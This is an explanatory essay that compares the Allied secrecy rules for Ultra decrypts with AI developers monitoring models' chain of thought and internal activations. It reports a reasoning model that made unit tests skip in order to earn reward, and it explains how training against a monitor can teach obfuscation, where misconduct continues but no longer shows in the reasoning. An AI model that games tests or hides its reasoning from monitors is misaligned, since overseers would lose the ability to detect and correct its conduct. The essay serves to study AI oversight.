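# Ultra's secrecy rules and the question of training AI models against their monitors

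## What Ultra revealed and what AI developers can read in their models

Ultra was the Allied name for intelligence obtained in the Second World War by breaking high-grade enemy ciphers, chiefly those of the German Enigma and Lorenz machines. The Allies would lose this intelligence if the Germans stopped trusting their ciphers, so they set strict rules about who could see it and how commanders could act on it. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now have sources of information with a similar weakness. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and researchers can also take measurements from inside a model while it runs. Either source can expose misconduct that isn't visible in the finished work. But if developers train a model until the misconduct stops showing up, the model may be behaving better, or it may be misbehaving as before without leaving signs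 they can find.

Enemy radio traffic and a model's reasoning can both serve as verification channels. A verification channel is a source of information about someone's real conduct or intentions that an observer uses to check what they say or show.

### The ciphers and the people who read them

The codebreakers worked at Bletchley Park, a country estate in Buckinghamshire that housed the Government Code and Cypher School. The number of codebreakers, signallers and other staff rose from about 120 in 1939 to about 7,000 at the start of 1944, according to Hinsley's lecture *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1993). Hinsley worked at Bletchley and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence.

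Enigma was an electro-mechanical machine whose rotating wheels replaced each letter of a message with another. Sender and receiver had to set their machines the same way, and the setting, or key, changed every day at midnight, so codebreakers who knew how the machine worked still had to find the day's key. The German army, navy, air force, railways and secret service all used their own keys, and at one time about fifty were in use at once. Alan Turing and his colleagues designed a machine called the Bombe to search for the settings. For the army and navy keys, they also needed captured material before the Bombe could make progress. Hinsley recalled that once the system was running, the highest-priority keys would be solved by breakfast, and for the rest of that day the staff could read each message as soon as they intercepted it.

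Lorenz belonged to a family of teleprinter ciphers that the British called Fish. They were harder to break, and Bletchley attacked them with Colossus, one of the first electronic computers. Even then, the staff generally read only four or five Fish links at a time, mostly five to seven days late. The delay did less harm than one might expect. Hinsley (1992) explained in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* that most Enigma traffic passed at or below army level, while Fish connected Berlin with its armies and army groups and carried orders, intentions and strategic assessments.

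By late 1941 Bletchley was decrypting about 30,000 Enigma messages a month, and Hinsley gives a later peak of 90,000 a month for Enigma and Fish together. He estimated that Ultra shortened the war in Europe by at least two years. That figure depends on guesses about how the war would have gone without Ultra, and some historians put the gain at a few months. Coverage was also incomplete. Bletchley could not read the Atlantic U-boats' messages from February 1942, when they adopted an Enigma with a fourth wheel, until December.

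### How decrypts showed whether the Germans believed the double agents

Much of this traffic concerned ships, supplies and troops. The messages of the Abwehr, the German military intelligence service, matter most for the comparison with AI.

From September 1940 the Abwehr tried to get spies into Britain. MI5, the British security service, caught them and turned many into double agents, who went on reporting to the Germans, usually by radio or in secret writing, while the British decided what went into the reports. The historian Christopher Andrew, in *MI5 in World War II*, counts 120 German agents whom MI5 turned during the war. From January 1941 the Twenty Committee (XX in Roman numerals, a double cross) met every week to decide what the agents could give away. Its chairman, an Oxford historian, wrote an internal account in 1945 that was published as *The Double-Cross System in the War of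 1939 to 1945* (Masterman, 1972). In it he claimed that the British "actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country" between the fall of France in 1940 and the return of British armies there in 1944.

A lie was useful only if it came from an agent the Germans trusted, and agents earned that trust through months or years of largely truthful reports. The committee had to weigh the harm of releasing each true fact against a benefit that might never arrive. Masterman compared this to holding shares in a great many doubtful gold mines. Without some view of the German side, MI5 would have had little idea whether Berlin's trust in an agent was growing, or whether the Germans had seen through him and were playing along.

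That view came from decrypts. Abwehr officers forwarded the agents' reports to Berlin and exchanged messages about them, and Bletchley read the traffic. Codebreaking was still an official secret when Masterman wrote, so he mentions only "secret sources", which let the British see that the reports reached Berlin, that the Germans believed them, and that competing reports, with a few exceptions, carried less weight. Norman Holmes Pearson, who knew many of the cases from his own war work, wrote in the book's foreword that the enemy's reception of such reports "was the test of any plan of deception".

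The double agents did not control this traffic. It relayed their reports, but Abwehr officers wrote the messages for readers inside their own service, and neither an agent nor his British case officer had any say in what those officers thought of a report. An agent might fool his case officer, or even slip an agreed warning sign into a transmission, but he could not dictate how the Germans discussed it among themselves afterwards. The decrypts could therefore give the British a check on him that did not depend on his own account.

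The British broke into the Abwehr's radio traffic in stages, with help from a double agent. SNOW, a Welsh-born electrical engineer and MI5's first double agent of the war, was in radio contact with his German controllers. According to HistoryNet, the British learned the frequencies, hours and message headings of the Abwehr's Hamburg station from those contacts, which let them pick out its other traffic; by April 1940 they were beginning to read messages in the simpler pencil-and-paper ciphers. Herbert Hart, who headed the MI5 section that analysed the decrypts, also traced the first break to SNOW, according to the summary of his post-war report in Paperless Archives' *World War II*.

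The Abwehr's version of Enigma took longer to break. Hinsley said in 1993 that Bletchley read all the Abwehr's Enigma signals and so captured every spy on arrival. A letter to the journal *Cryptologia*, printed in *The German Enigma Cipher Machine*, corrects him on the dates, placing the first such decrypt on 25 December 1941, more than a year after the spies started to arrive. The National Archives' *Government Code and Cypher School*, the catalogue entry for the surviving decrypts, also puts the break in that month, and it separates the hand-cipher decrypts (ISOS) from the machine decrypts (ISK). For the first fifteen months, then, the check on the double agents depended on hand ciphers, which do not strictly fit a definition of Ultra as high-grade material.

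The decrypts could show that Berlin believed a double agent's report, but not that it lacked information to contradict the report. MI5 long assumed that Germany had other spies still at large in Britain, whose reports Berlin could compare with those of the double agents. It had some reason to, since one agent's instructions were to order late breakfasts at a particular London hotel until a German contact approached him. The assumption was false, and Masterman thought that the resulting caution had wasted good opportunities for deception.

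Still, MI5 was better placed than a service that had to judge its agents by their reports alone. According to Andrew, Soviet intelligence had several excellent sources inside the British government but found their material too good to be true. In 1943 it concluded that the sources were part of a British double cross, and it did not accept their intelligence as genuine until a few months before D-Day.

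### What a developer can read in a model

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that produces text a small piece at a time. A reasoning model is a language model that writes working notes, called its chain of thought (CoT), before it answers or takes an action such as editing a file. The notes are mostly in ordinary language, so a person can follow them, but they may leave out some of what influenced the answer.

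Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task, such as a programming problem, many times. A grader, which may be a simple program or another model, scores each attempt to set its reward. Training then adjusts the model's numbers to make highly rewarded attempts more likely, and the process repeats over many tasks. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem, but training reinforces whatever methods earn the reward, including ones the developer never foresaw and would not want.

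Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In an example from OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a model was given a partly written program and told to make all the unit tests pass. A unit test runs one piece of a program and compares the result with the right answer, so the honest way to pass is to finish the program. The model instead made the testing tool skip every test by adding a few lines to the test suite's configuration. A grader that checks only for failed tests would find none. A model can get the same effect by editing a test directly, for instance by deleting the line that makes the comparison.

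In this case the model described the trick in its chain of thought before it changed anything, writing that it could define a function to skip all the tests. OpenAI found that its reasoning models at the time often stated such plans openly, even using the phrase "Let's hack".

Training produces far more reasoning than people can read, so developers use a monitor, a program that reads a model's reasoning, actions or internal states and flags misconduct. The monitor is often another language model. OpenAI prompted GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, to do this task. A reviewer may never find a bug that a model has planted in 10,000 lines of new code, but can easily spot a sentence in the model's reasoning that describes the bug. A model's monitorability is how well a monitor can predict the model's conduct from the reasoning it reads.

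Developers can also look beneath the text. As a model processes each word, the layers of its network compute long lists of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads these activations to detect a property such as deception. To build one, researchers collect activations from cases where they already know the answer, say a few thousand honest statements and a few thousand lies, and fit a set of weights that separates the two groups. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

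p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If p passes a chosen threshold, the probe raises a flag. A probe picks up whatever separates the examples, so if they are chosen carelessly, it may detect the subject or tone of the statements rather than lying. Probes are one kind of interpretability signal, which is any measurement taken from a model's internal states.

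### How acting on a channel can spoil it

Abwehr officers wrote frankly because they thought only colleagues could read their messages. As far as anyone knows, the model in OpenAI's example had no such belief, but its training had never penalized frank reasoning. In both cases, the observer learned something true because neither the officers nor the model adjusted what they wrote with the observer in mind.

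If the Abwehr had discovered that the British were reading its messages, it could have changed its ciphers. Bletchley would then have lost the traffic and known it, as happened with the U-boats in 1942. The Abwehr could instead have kept the old ciphers and filled the messages with whatever it wanted MI5 to believe. That would have been much worse, and MI5 was well placed to understand this because it was deceiving the Abwehr in the same way through the double agents.

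The Allies could read German messages without alerting the Germans, but acting on them was risky. A ship sunk with no apparent explanation for how it was found was a hint that the Allies had known where to look. Hinsley thought that if the Germans had firmly confirmed that their ciphers were being read, they would have made them secure, which would have been difficult but not impossible. The Allies therefore regulated the use of Ultra.

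For an AI developer the use in question is training. Suppose that a developer lets the monitor's verdict lower the reward:

reward = grader's score − λ × monitor's flag

The flag is 1 if the monitor objects and 0 if it does not, and λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty. Training with this penalty is training against a monitor, and the arithmetic is the same if the flag comes from a probe. A model that skips the tests and says so in its CoT now loses reward. A model that skips them after writing a few harmless-looking remarks about the code gets the same reward as one that finishes the program honestly, because the grader's score is just as high and the flag is 0 in both cases. Obfuscation is misconduct that continues when the model's reasoning or internal states no longer show it to the monitor. OpenAI reported obfuscation in its own experiments with such a penalty.

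The monitor flags the model less often whether the model has stopped cheating or has only stopped showing it. To find out which has happened, the developer needs a held-out signal, one that was not used in training.

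## The Allied rules for acting on Ultra

The Allies acted on Ultra throughout the war, provided the Germans could explain the action in some other way. This other explanation, called cover, might be a reconnaissance aircraft that the Germans had seen, a prisoner who could have talked, or an invented spy.

By 1943 the British had put their practice into written regulations. In June of that year, the Government Code and Cypher School and the US War Department agreed that officers of both countries would follow these rules when using the intelligence. Under the same agreement, the Americans took the main responsibility for reading Japanese army and air force traffic, and the British for German and Italian. The War Department (1943) filed the British text with the agreement as Appendix B.

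### What the regulations required

The regulations named four ways the enemy might come to suspect Ultra: capturing a document, intercepting a message, hearing something from a prisoner, or noticing an ill-considered action. Each commander-in-chief was personally responsible for making sure his officers followed the rules against all four.

The first precaution was to limit the number of readers. Normally only the generals and air officers commanding whole armies and air forces received Ultra. Each could share it with his personal representative, his senior intelligence officer and his senior operations officer, but could not show it to anyone else, read it to them or discuss it with them. The corps and divisions that did most of the fighting had no access, so their officers could not reveal the secret if a German patrol captured them.

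Readers had to burn each message as soon as they had acted on it. Only the commander-in-chief's headquarters could keep records based on Ultra, and nobody could carry a message outside his own headquarters. Even the part of the regulations that defined the material was marked to be burned after reading.

This left most of the people who had to act on Ultra unaware that it existed. If an army commander wanted a subordinate to use a decrypt, he had to issue an ordinary operational order, worded so that the Germans could not trace it to Ultra if they obtained it. The order could never contain the precise time, date or place of an enemy operation. If a decrypt showed a supply column leaving a certain depot at four in the morning, a German officer who saw both the German order and a British order to attack that column at that hour would know how the British had got the information. An order to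 patrol the road overnight might bring troops to the same spot without giving him that proof. The British had good reason to worry about interception, since according to Hinsley the Germans were reading the cipher of the American military attaché in Cairo from January to June 1942.

Because careful wording could not disguise an attack, no commander could strike a specific target at sea or on land that Ultra had revealed unless appropriate air or land reconnaissance had also taken place. American regulations of August 1945 for lower-grade intelligence show how such reconnaissance was meant to work. They are reprinted in the United States Communications Intelligence Board's *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT* (communications intelligence). Where practicable, the reconnaissance had to be early enough, and done in such a way, that the enemy would believe it had prompted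 the attack.

In general, the rule was that the enemy must not be able to trace an action to Ultra "alone". A German officer might still consider a broken cipher as a possible cause of a loss, but the Allied commander had to make sure that there was also a more ordinary possible explanation.

Routine bombing sometimes provided cover for acting on Ultra. USCIB quotes a wartime staff report on a period when Allied aircraft were attacking inhabited places a dozen miles behind the German front every day. If Ultra showed a division assembling in one village, the staff could add that village to the next list of targets. The Germans had little reason to ask why the Allies had picked it, because the Allies were also bombing the villages around it.

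Pilots needed more information than most people outside the circle, and they were more likely than generals to be captured. Briefing officers could give them only details that were essential to the operation and could have come from another source, such as air reconnaissance. A pilot might therefore know that he was looking for tankers in a certain area without knowing that anyone had read their sailing orders, so he couldn't reveal this to interrogators if he were shot down.

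A commander who followed all these rules would sometimes have to let a target go. Under the British regulations, "a momentary tactical advantage" was not sufficient ground for taking any risk with the source. In the US Navy Department's order *Control of dissemination and use of communication intelligence* (1943), Admiral Ernest King used almost the same phrase but wrote that such an advantage was "seldom worth the risk". King's wording, unlike the British, left an officer room to decide that his was the rare case.

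The stated reason for these rules was that if the enemy came to suspect Ultra, the Allies would probably lose it for ever, which "would vitally affect operations on all fronts". The German services all relied on Enigma, so a suspicious sinking in the Mediterranean could have prompted changes that also stopped Bletchley from reading U-boat traffic in the Atlantic. King wrote that past disclosures had invariably led the enemy to change his communications at once, wiping out weeks or months of work.

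A general who skipped a precaution when acting on Ultra would get all the benefit in his own battle, while most of the risk would fall on commanders he might never meet. This made him a poor judge of whether the risk was worth taking, and the Allies did not leave that decision to him.

### Boniface and the Special Liaison Units

Early in the war, the British hid the source of Ultra intelligence from most of the people who received it. They attributed decrypts to secret agents, especially "Boniface", a fictional master spy who supposedly ran a network across Germany for MI6, the British foreign intelligence service. If the enemy learned of a suspiciously accurate report, it would then look for a traitor instead of changing its ciphers.

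The disguise extended to the form of the messages. *Churchill and Intelligence* (Gilbert, 2011) describes a decrypt that Churchill sent in May 1941 to General Wavell, the commander-in-chief in the Middle East. It had the prefix OL, a type of prefix the British used for messages from an individual spy, so that anyone but Wavell who saw it would think it came from an agent. In April 1943, Churchill was still calling decrypts "Boniface" in telegrams to his generals.

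Brigadier John Tiltman, a senior British codebreaker, told the USCIB reviewer after the war that pretending the reports came from spies had a drawback. Officers who knew the truth used the reports properly. Others guessed it and sometimes used the reports carelessly, because nobody had briefed them or could control them. A third group believed the story and threw the reports away as the work of "untrustworthy scoundrels". The British had dropped the disguise by the end of 1943. The review attributes this to political reasons, not to any failure of the cover, but Tiltman's account shows that officers who did not know where a report came from could not know how far to trust it or how careful to be with it.

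The other way was to tell a few officers the truth and watch what they did with it. Special Liaison Units, small British teams attached to each headquarters that received Ultra, did this work. The first served with British forces in France in 1940, and by the end of the war there were about forty. Each unit received the messages by radio in its own ciphers and decoded them. An officer took them to the commander, usually stayed while he read them, then took them back and destroyed them. The men were junior in rank to avoid attention, but under the 1943 agreement the officer in charge had direct access to the commander-in-chief and advised him on using the material safely.

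Revised regulations, which USCIB reprints, took effect in April 1944 and gave the units further duties. They had to keep a list of every authorised reader at their headquarters and a log of every copy. Below the level of an army group (a formation of several armies), they also had to recover and destroy each copy. New readers signed a form stating that they understood the penalties for breaking secrecy during or after the war. An officer who had known Ultra closely was not supposed to move to a post where the enemy might capture him.

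General George Marshall, the US Army chief of staff, set out the arrangements for American commands in a letter of 15 March 1944 to General Eisenhower, who commanded the Allied forces preparing to invade France. The Special Liaison Units would continue to deliver Ultra. They answered to the head of the Government Code and Cypher School, not to the American general whose headquarters they served. Marshall also assigned one or more American officers to each field command that received Ultra. These officers, known as representatives, trained at Bletchley and then worked on the command's intelligence staff. They had to present Ultra to the commander in a form he could use, combine it with other intelligence, and advise him how to act on it without endangering the source.

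About 28 officers held these posts in Europe. Most had been lawyers in civilian life and only two were regular soldiers, according to a postwar army study in the records of the US National Security Agency. They used cover titles such as "Russian Liaison". Several valued being only on loan to the command because it made it easier to enforce security on officers who outranked them.

The representatives found the rule on cover the hardest to enforce. Commanders were judged on their battles, and the temptation to use Ultra improperly was at times "well-nigh irresistible". Daily reminders and directives from above did not fully remove it, and one representative put up a poster that reduced the regulations to five simple precepts. Representatives could vet written summaries before they went out, but they could not check every order and conversation, so the system still depended on generals following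 the rules.

The representatives spent much of their time getting true information to people who were not allowed to know its origin. In Italy, if Ultra showed that a German division was moving up to the front, the staff might say that air photographs or prisoners suggested it, but only if genuine photographs or prisoners did. Otherwise, they could write that the Germans would probably send reinforcements after recent casualties, and name five divisions that might come, including the one they knew had its orders. The French First Army, which fought under American command in 1944 and 1945, received no Ultra. When something urgent concerned it, the American representatives usually managed "to concoct an approximately correct story" from agents' reports, aerial reconnaissance and similar sources.

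The same officers helped arrange cover for attacks. In March 1945 a German message revealed that two factories were making all the medium howitzer ammunition for the Western Front. The Allied air forces knew of both factories but had never bombed them because they had not realised their importance. Bombing only those two would have invited the Germans to ask what the Allies had learned and how. The US Ninth Air Force destroyed them within hours and bombed at least two similar targets nearby as cover.

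Cover reconnaissance could also produce new intelligence. When Ultra showed German fighters at two landing grounds in Normandy, the aircraft sent to photograph them also photographed a third field that had not appeared in Ultra at the time. The Allies attacked all three the next day.

### A convoy to Benghazi

The Mediterranean campaign shows how the rules worked together, and that the practice predated the 1943 text. Rommel's army in North Africa depended on supplies shipped from Italy. At the end of June 1941, Bletchley broke a machine cipher that the Italians used for messages about this shipping. According to Hinsley, this yielded 600 decrypts in July 1941, rising to 4,000 in July 1942.

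In early November 1941, two convoys were carrying fuel oil and military supplies to Rommel by way of Benghazi, in Libya. Gilbert relates that decrypts gave the British the convoys' precise routes and timings. The British could have sent an attacking force straight to the convoys, but survivors could then have reported that the British went directly to ships they had no visible means of finding.

Before an attack, a reconnaissance aircraft would sight the ships, flying where the convoy's lookouts could see it. The lookouts would report the aircraft, and after the attack their superiors would conclude that the convoy had the bad luck to be spotted. The sighting explained how the Allies knew where the convoy was, so the superiors would not infer that the Allies were reading their messages.

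After the sighting, a naval signal from Malta gave details of the convoy. This alarmed Churchill, who asked the head of MI6, Stewart Menzies, whether the signal had revealed the source. Menzies replied that it was based on the aircraft sighting, not the decrypts, and that the two agreed because they concerned the same ships. An Axis codebreaker who read the signal would therefore have found that its information came from a sighting report. The sighting also hid the source from most of the British sailors and airmen involved, who could act on the aircraft's report without needing to know about the decrypts.

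Menzies did not explain why the aircraft was in that area. Gilbert credits the decrypts with making the convoy's destruction possible, so they very probably guided the search too. If so, the sighting was genuine but owed little to chance.

The crews of the search aircraft were the hardest people to deceive. An airman who repeatedly flew to a given patch of sea and found a convoy there would start to wonder how his commanders knew where to look. He might say so to others in Malta, or to a German interrogator if he was captured. According to histories of the campaign, the British therefore sent two or three extra flights to search other areas at the same time as the flight they expected to find the ships. Most of the extra flights found nothing, which made the successful search look like luck. These decoy searches protected the secret chiefly from the Allies' own crews. Gilbert does not mention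 any for the November convoys, so it is uncertain whether the British used them then.

The British then sank the ships, and Churchill passed the news to Roosevelt. The regulations of 1943 would have required precautions after the attack as well. No summary could mention Ultra, however few people would read it, and nobody could ever quote ship names learned from Ultra. A British report naming a ship that no airman had been close enough to identify would have defeated the purpose of the reconnaissance flight.

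Churchill stayed nervous about the land battle as well. General Auchinleck, Wavell's successor, opened an offensive in the desert later that month. On its fifth day, Churchill asked him to let nothing from Ultra into the battle zone except as statements on Auchinleck's own authority, with "not too close a coincidence". Two days later, Churchill asked Auchinleck to burn his copies while at the front.

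Coincidence was harder to avoid over a whole campaign than in a single attack. According to Hinsley, Axis losses rose before and during Auchinleck's offensive from 20 to 50 per cent of all ships that sailed. A visible aircraft could explain any one of those sinkings, but it explained less well how the British found so many convoys. An officer who studied the losses together might have wondered how many aircraft the British had. Appendix B required each attack to have its own cover but did not limit how often commanders could use Ultra. Gilbert notes that by March 1943 decrypts were showing that the Germans had grown suspicious of how much the British knew.

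## What the Ultra rules cost and whether they worked

Axis officers noticed how often the Allies found their convoys. According to Hinsley, they suspected that the Allies had about 400 submarines in the Mediterranean and a huge fleet of reconnaissance aircraft on Malta. The Allies actually had 25 submarines and, at times, as few as three aircraft. The cover flights had worked so well there that the Axis overestimated the Allied force instead of suspecting that their cipher was broken.

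The Germans investigated Enigma several times and received direct reports that their enemies had read it, yet they used it until the end of the war. Allied care explains part of this, but German mistakes, which the Allies could not have counted on, explain much of the rest.

### The German inquiries

Admiral Karl Dönitz commanded the U-boats by radio from shore, so he depended heavily on his ciphers and repeatedly asked whether they were safe. The most important of these inquiries, described in a Naval Submarine League digest of the historian Timothy Mulligan's research, came in the autumn of 1941, after Allied convoys had begun to slip past the lines of waiting U-boats. On 19 September the Naval War Staff assured Dönitz that nobody could have penetrated the cipher, but it opened an investigation. Nine days later he learned that a British submarine had surprised his boats at a refuelling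 rendezvous in the Cape Verde Islands. He told the staff that either the enemy had the ciphers or someone had committed treason. By October, Bletchley was reading U-boat messages about 26 hours after transmission.

The staff reported on 24 October, after examining four pieces of evidence:

- A British message of 6 September showed surprising knowledge of U-boats on their way to the South Atlantic. The staff noted that these boats had earlier radioed their positions west of Spain and that one had sunk a Dutch tanker, which gave the British enough to work out where they were going.
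- One of the boats at the Cape Verde rendezvous had named the bay in an enciphered message. The investigators noticed this, but they thought the British would have sent more than one submarine to an ambush. They decided that it had been scouting likely refuelling places.
- The British had captured the supply ship *Gedania* and a submarine, U-570, and might have taken an Enigma machine. The staff concluded that both crews had had time to destroy the most important codebooks, and that the machine was of little use without them.
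- A British shipping order of 17 September seemed to reflect knowledge of U-boat patrols. The staff put this down to sightings, air reconnaissance and direction-finding, which locates a transmitter by comparing the bearings of its signal from several stations.

Each explanation was plausible, but the staff looked for the most probable source of each incident separately and seem not to have asked how likely it was that ordinary sources had produced all four. If, purely for illustration, ordinary sources had an even chance of accounting for each incident, and the four were independent, the chance of their accounting for all four would be only 1 in 16. A broken cipher would have explained them all. Cover was arranged for one action at a time, which suited it to deceiving staff who investigated one incident at a time.

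In December, Dönitz reported that a "special source" had confirmed that U-570's crew had destroyed its cipher papers. Prisoners may have told him in coded letters home, but Mulligan did not rule out that British intelligence had let the message through or even supplied it.

In February 1943, Dönitz asked again whether the ciphers were secure. His staff again concluded that they were, and concentrated on Allied radar. He had better evidence that August. *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), a Times Higher Education review of Rebecca Ratcliff's book, reports that U-boat command logged a warning from an agent inside the US Navy that the Americans were reading Enigma signals. The Germans had also noticed that Allied forces were turning up at every U-boat rendezvous in early August. The naval command left the matter unresolved and preferred to blame radar and treason, according to Meyer's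 *Der Fall WICHER*, an article later declassified by the US National Security Agency. That same month, the German navy formed a new section to study radar and other Allied means of finding U-boats, according to a history from the Naval History and Heritage Command.

### The blackout of 1942

Erskine explains in *Breaking Naval Enigma (Dolphin and Shark)* that Bletchley's codebreakers had worked out the wiring of the fourth rotor by December 1941, before the Atlantic U-boats adopted it on 1 February 1942. The codebreakers were shut out because the U-boats combined the new rotor with their own key, called Triton, and a new edition of the codebook they used to shorten weather reports.

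Bletchley had depended on those weather reports. To search for a day's settings, a Bombe needed a crib, a stretch of a message whose original text the codebreakers knew or could guess. German weather stations repeated the U-boats' observations in another cipher, which Bletchley could read. With the old codebook, the staff could turn an observation back into the exact text a U-boat's operator had typed into his Enigma. Bletchley lost these cribs when the new edition came into use, so the Bombes could no longer search for the settings.

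On 30 October 1942, British sailors boarded a sinking submarine, U-559, near Port Said and recovered the new codebook. Two of them drowned. Bletchley then found that the operators left the fourth rotor in a neutral position when enciphering weather reports, which made the machine behave like the old one. A Bombe search that would otherwise have taken 442 hours took about 17. On 13 December, Bletchley began sending the Admiralty U-boat positions again.

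The blackout gives a rough idea of how much Ultra helped. Beesly, Rohwer and Knowles presented *Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic* at a symposium in 1977. In it, Jürgen Rohwer, a German naval historian, calculated that U-boats intercepted 4 per cent of North Atlantic convoys in the summer of 1941, when Bletchley was reading their messages promptly. They intercepted 18 per cent later that year, when decrypts came with short delays, and 34 per cent in the second half of 1942, when there were no decrypts. The number of U-boats on the route hardly grew between the last two periods. But the loss of Ultra did not cause all of the increase, because German codebreakers were reading the Allied convoy cipher at the time.

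Crypto Museum's *Enigma M4* puts the first deliveries of the four-rotor Enigma at around May 1941. Bletchley did not read naval Enigma quickly enough to be useful until June, so a careless Allied attack based on U-boat decrypts cannot have prompted the design. The museum attributes the machine to Dönitz's serious doubts about Enigma. He did have such doubts in April 1941, but they were apparently unfounded at that point.

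The German navy also introduced Triton to cope with growing radio traffic. Rohwer found that U-boat traffic rose from a daily average of 192 messages in 1939 to 473 in 1941 and 1,200 in 1942. The navy split the traffic between more keys so that fewer messages would share the same settings. According to the Naval Submarine League, the change to Triton was already planned when the staff finished its inquiry in October 1941. The capture of U-570 made the change more urgent, and the staff cut the number of commands that could read the new cipher. Suspicion therefore probably sped up the change and restricted access to the cipher, but the Germans would have made the change anyway.

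Crypto Museum argues that the sudden blackout should have proved to the Germans that the Allies had been reading the old cipher, but the effect was hard to see. In early 1942, the U-boats were hunting individually off the American coast and needed little direction by radio. Rohwer found that losing the decrypts had limited consequences until July, when the U-boats returned to the convoy routes. By then the Germans could no longer cleanly compare the months before and after the change.

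### Why the Germans kept trusting Enigma

Enigma's first manufacturer had advertised more than 15 million million possible substitutions for each letter, according to Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence*. German specialists thought no enemy could search that many possibilities in time to use the results. They were right that trying every setting in turn would take too long, but a Bombe with a good crib could rule out huge numbers of settings without trying them individually.

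The Germans kept their confidence in Enigma even after finding proof that it had once been broken. Meyer relates that in late 1939 the German army found decrypts in captured Polish papers, which showed that the Poles had read Enigma before the war. The prisoners they questioned could not explain how. The army corrected a weakness in the operating procedure, raised the number of plugboard connections, which swapped pairs of letters, from six to ten, and stopped investigating. When two Polish officers confirmed the story in 1943 or 1944, German specialists treated it as a problem they had already fixed.

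German secrecy also helped protect Ultra, because nobody responsible for judging Enigma's security had all the evidence. The army apparently never told the navy about the Polish decrypts, and the armed forces high command never heard about the agent's warning from Washington. Meyer blames a 1940 order from Hitler that restricted secret information.

The German navy's own codebreakers added to its false confidence that its ciphers were secure. Until June 1943 they read many of the Admiralty's daily estimates of U-boat positions. These should have shown how much the British knew, but the British never mentioned decrypts in them, and they contained real errors because decrypts often came late and the Germans disguised the map positions in their messages. Direction-finding and sightings seemed enough to explain the parts that were accurate.

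The British showed the same complacency. Bletchley had discovered by August 1942 that the Germans had penetrated the Anglo-American convoy cipher, but the Admiralty did not replace it until the following June, according to The Independent's *Revealed*.

Meyer argues that the long success against Enigma does not prove that the Allied secrecy rules were correct or effective. He also rejects their central assumption, that any enemy knowledge of a codebreaking success will destroy it, because the Germans learned about the Polish success and kept using Enigma. Both points are sound, but his own evidence suggests that cover mattered. Allied attacks with no visible explanation eventually led the German navy to concede that the Allies had almost certainly read U-boat ciphers for a short period in 1943. Even then, it assumed that they had captured or bought the keys.

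The assumption that a traitor was to blame protected the source, since people who suspect a traitor change the keys but keep using the machine. In February 1943 a German factory was ready to produce an improved part that would have made the rotors move less regularly, but the authorities put off the decision because they still considered Enigma secure. They eventually ordered 12,000 of the parts, which were nearly finished when the war ended.

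German suspicion could also make Ultra less useful without ending it. In late 1942 the Luftwaffe's chief signals officer banned sending operational orders by radio, and Rommel's went by submarine cable. For the Ardennes offensive of December 1944, the Germans kept radio silence and sent operational orders by courier. Bletchley could read Enigma at the time, but it could not get the most important information that way.

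### Attacks that strained the rules

The Allies used U-boat decrypts mainly to steer convoys away from danger. This was safer than sinking ships in remote places, because a U-boat captain who saw an empty sea had little to report.

In June 1941, decrypts helped the Royal Navy catch seven German tankers and supply ships sent to support the battleship *Bismarck*. The usual account is that the Admiralty meant to spare two of them, so that the sweep would look less complete, but British warships met both by chance and attacked. One of those two was the *Gedania*, whose capture the German investigators considered that autumn.

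Popular histories describe a convoy of five ships that left Naples for North Africa at a critical moment. There was no time to arrange a reconnaissance flight, so the decision went to Churchill, who approved an attack based on Ultra alone. All five ships sank. To explain the attack, the Allies sent a radio message congratulating an invented spy in Naples, and in some versions the Germans decrypted and believed it. The trick fits the earlier use of "Boniface", but the story is usually told without a date, the names of the ships or a German document showing that anyone was fooled, so it is better treated as an anecdote than as evidence that the method worked.

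Differences over caution caused friction between the British and the Americans. Kenneth Knowles, who ran the US Navy's submarine tracking in the Atlantic, acknowledged in his 1977 paper that the Americans sometimes used Ultra more directly than the British did. He maintained that they always had a direction-finding fix or a sighting to support an attack, but admitted that they had once "skated on some pretty thin ice". But the Americans were stricter about who knew of Ultra. Only three people on the supreme headquarters staffs handled it, perhaps half a dozen senior officers knew it existed, and the operational commands were not told. The British let more people into the secret and discussed it with shore commands by scrambler telephone.

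The Americans risked exposing Ultra for large gains. In 1943 their navy used it to sink many of the submarines that refuelled other U-boats at sea. Erskine notes that each tanker had multiplied the effect of the boats it supplied.

The most revealing lapse came in March 1944, when forces under British command sank the submarine UIT-22 and the tanker *Brake* at a rendezvous in the Indian Ocean without an adequate cover story. According to Meyer, this set off a cipher crisis, and the German navy introduced special settings for individual U-boats. The navy still trusted its cipher machine and again officially blamed direction-finding. But the new settings hurt Allied codebreaking. Patrick Beesly, a former deputy head of the Admiralty's submarine plotting room, said that the Allies could not break such single-ship ciphers quickly enough.

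The Americans took a similar gamble against Japan, using decrypts that were not part of Ultra as defined here. On 14 April 1943 they read the schedule for a visit by Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the commander of the Japanese fleet, to an island near Bougainville. Four days later, American fighters flew hundreds of miles, met his aircraft on time and shot it down. The Americans spread a story that coastwatchers, observers hidden on the islands, had seen him leave. The Japanese did not conclude that their naval code had been broken and kept using it, with its routine changes, but that doesn't show that the risk was small.

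### ARCOS and a loss that lasted

In 1927 the British government deliberately revealed a source of this kind. In May, police raided the London offices of ARCOS, a Soviet trading company, but did not find the missing military document they were looking for. Ministers wanted to break off relations with Moscow and needed evidence of Soviet espionage and subversion, so they read decrypted Soviet telegrams aloud in the House of Commons. They could not disguise the source, because Moscow could compare the words with its own files.

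The Soviets responded by moving their diplomatic messages to one-time pads. A one-time pad enciphers each message with a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. If the users follow the rules, an attacker can't break it with any amount of captured traffic or computing power. The Government Code and Cypher School could not read high-grade Soviet diplomatic messages for the rest of the interwar period, although in the 1930s it read radio traffic of the Comintern, the Soviet-led organisation of foreign communist parties.

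Britain had quoted Soviet decrypts in public before, in 1920 and 1923. The Soviets changed their ciphers both times, but the codebreakers broke the new ones. The loss of 1927 lasted so long because the replacement ciphers were much stronger. Similarly, German knowledge of Bletchley's work would have done most harm if it had led the Germans to adopt a new machine rather than just new keys.

### What caution cost

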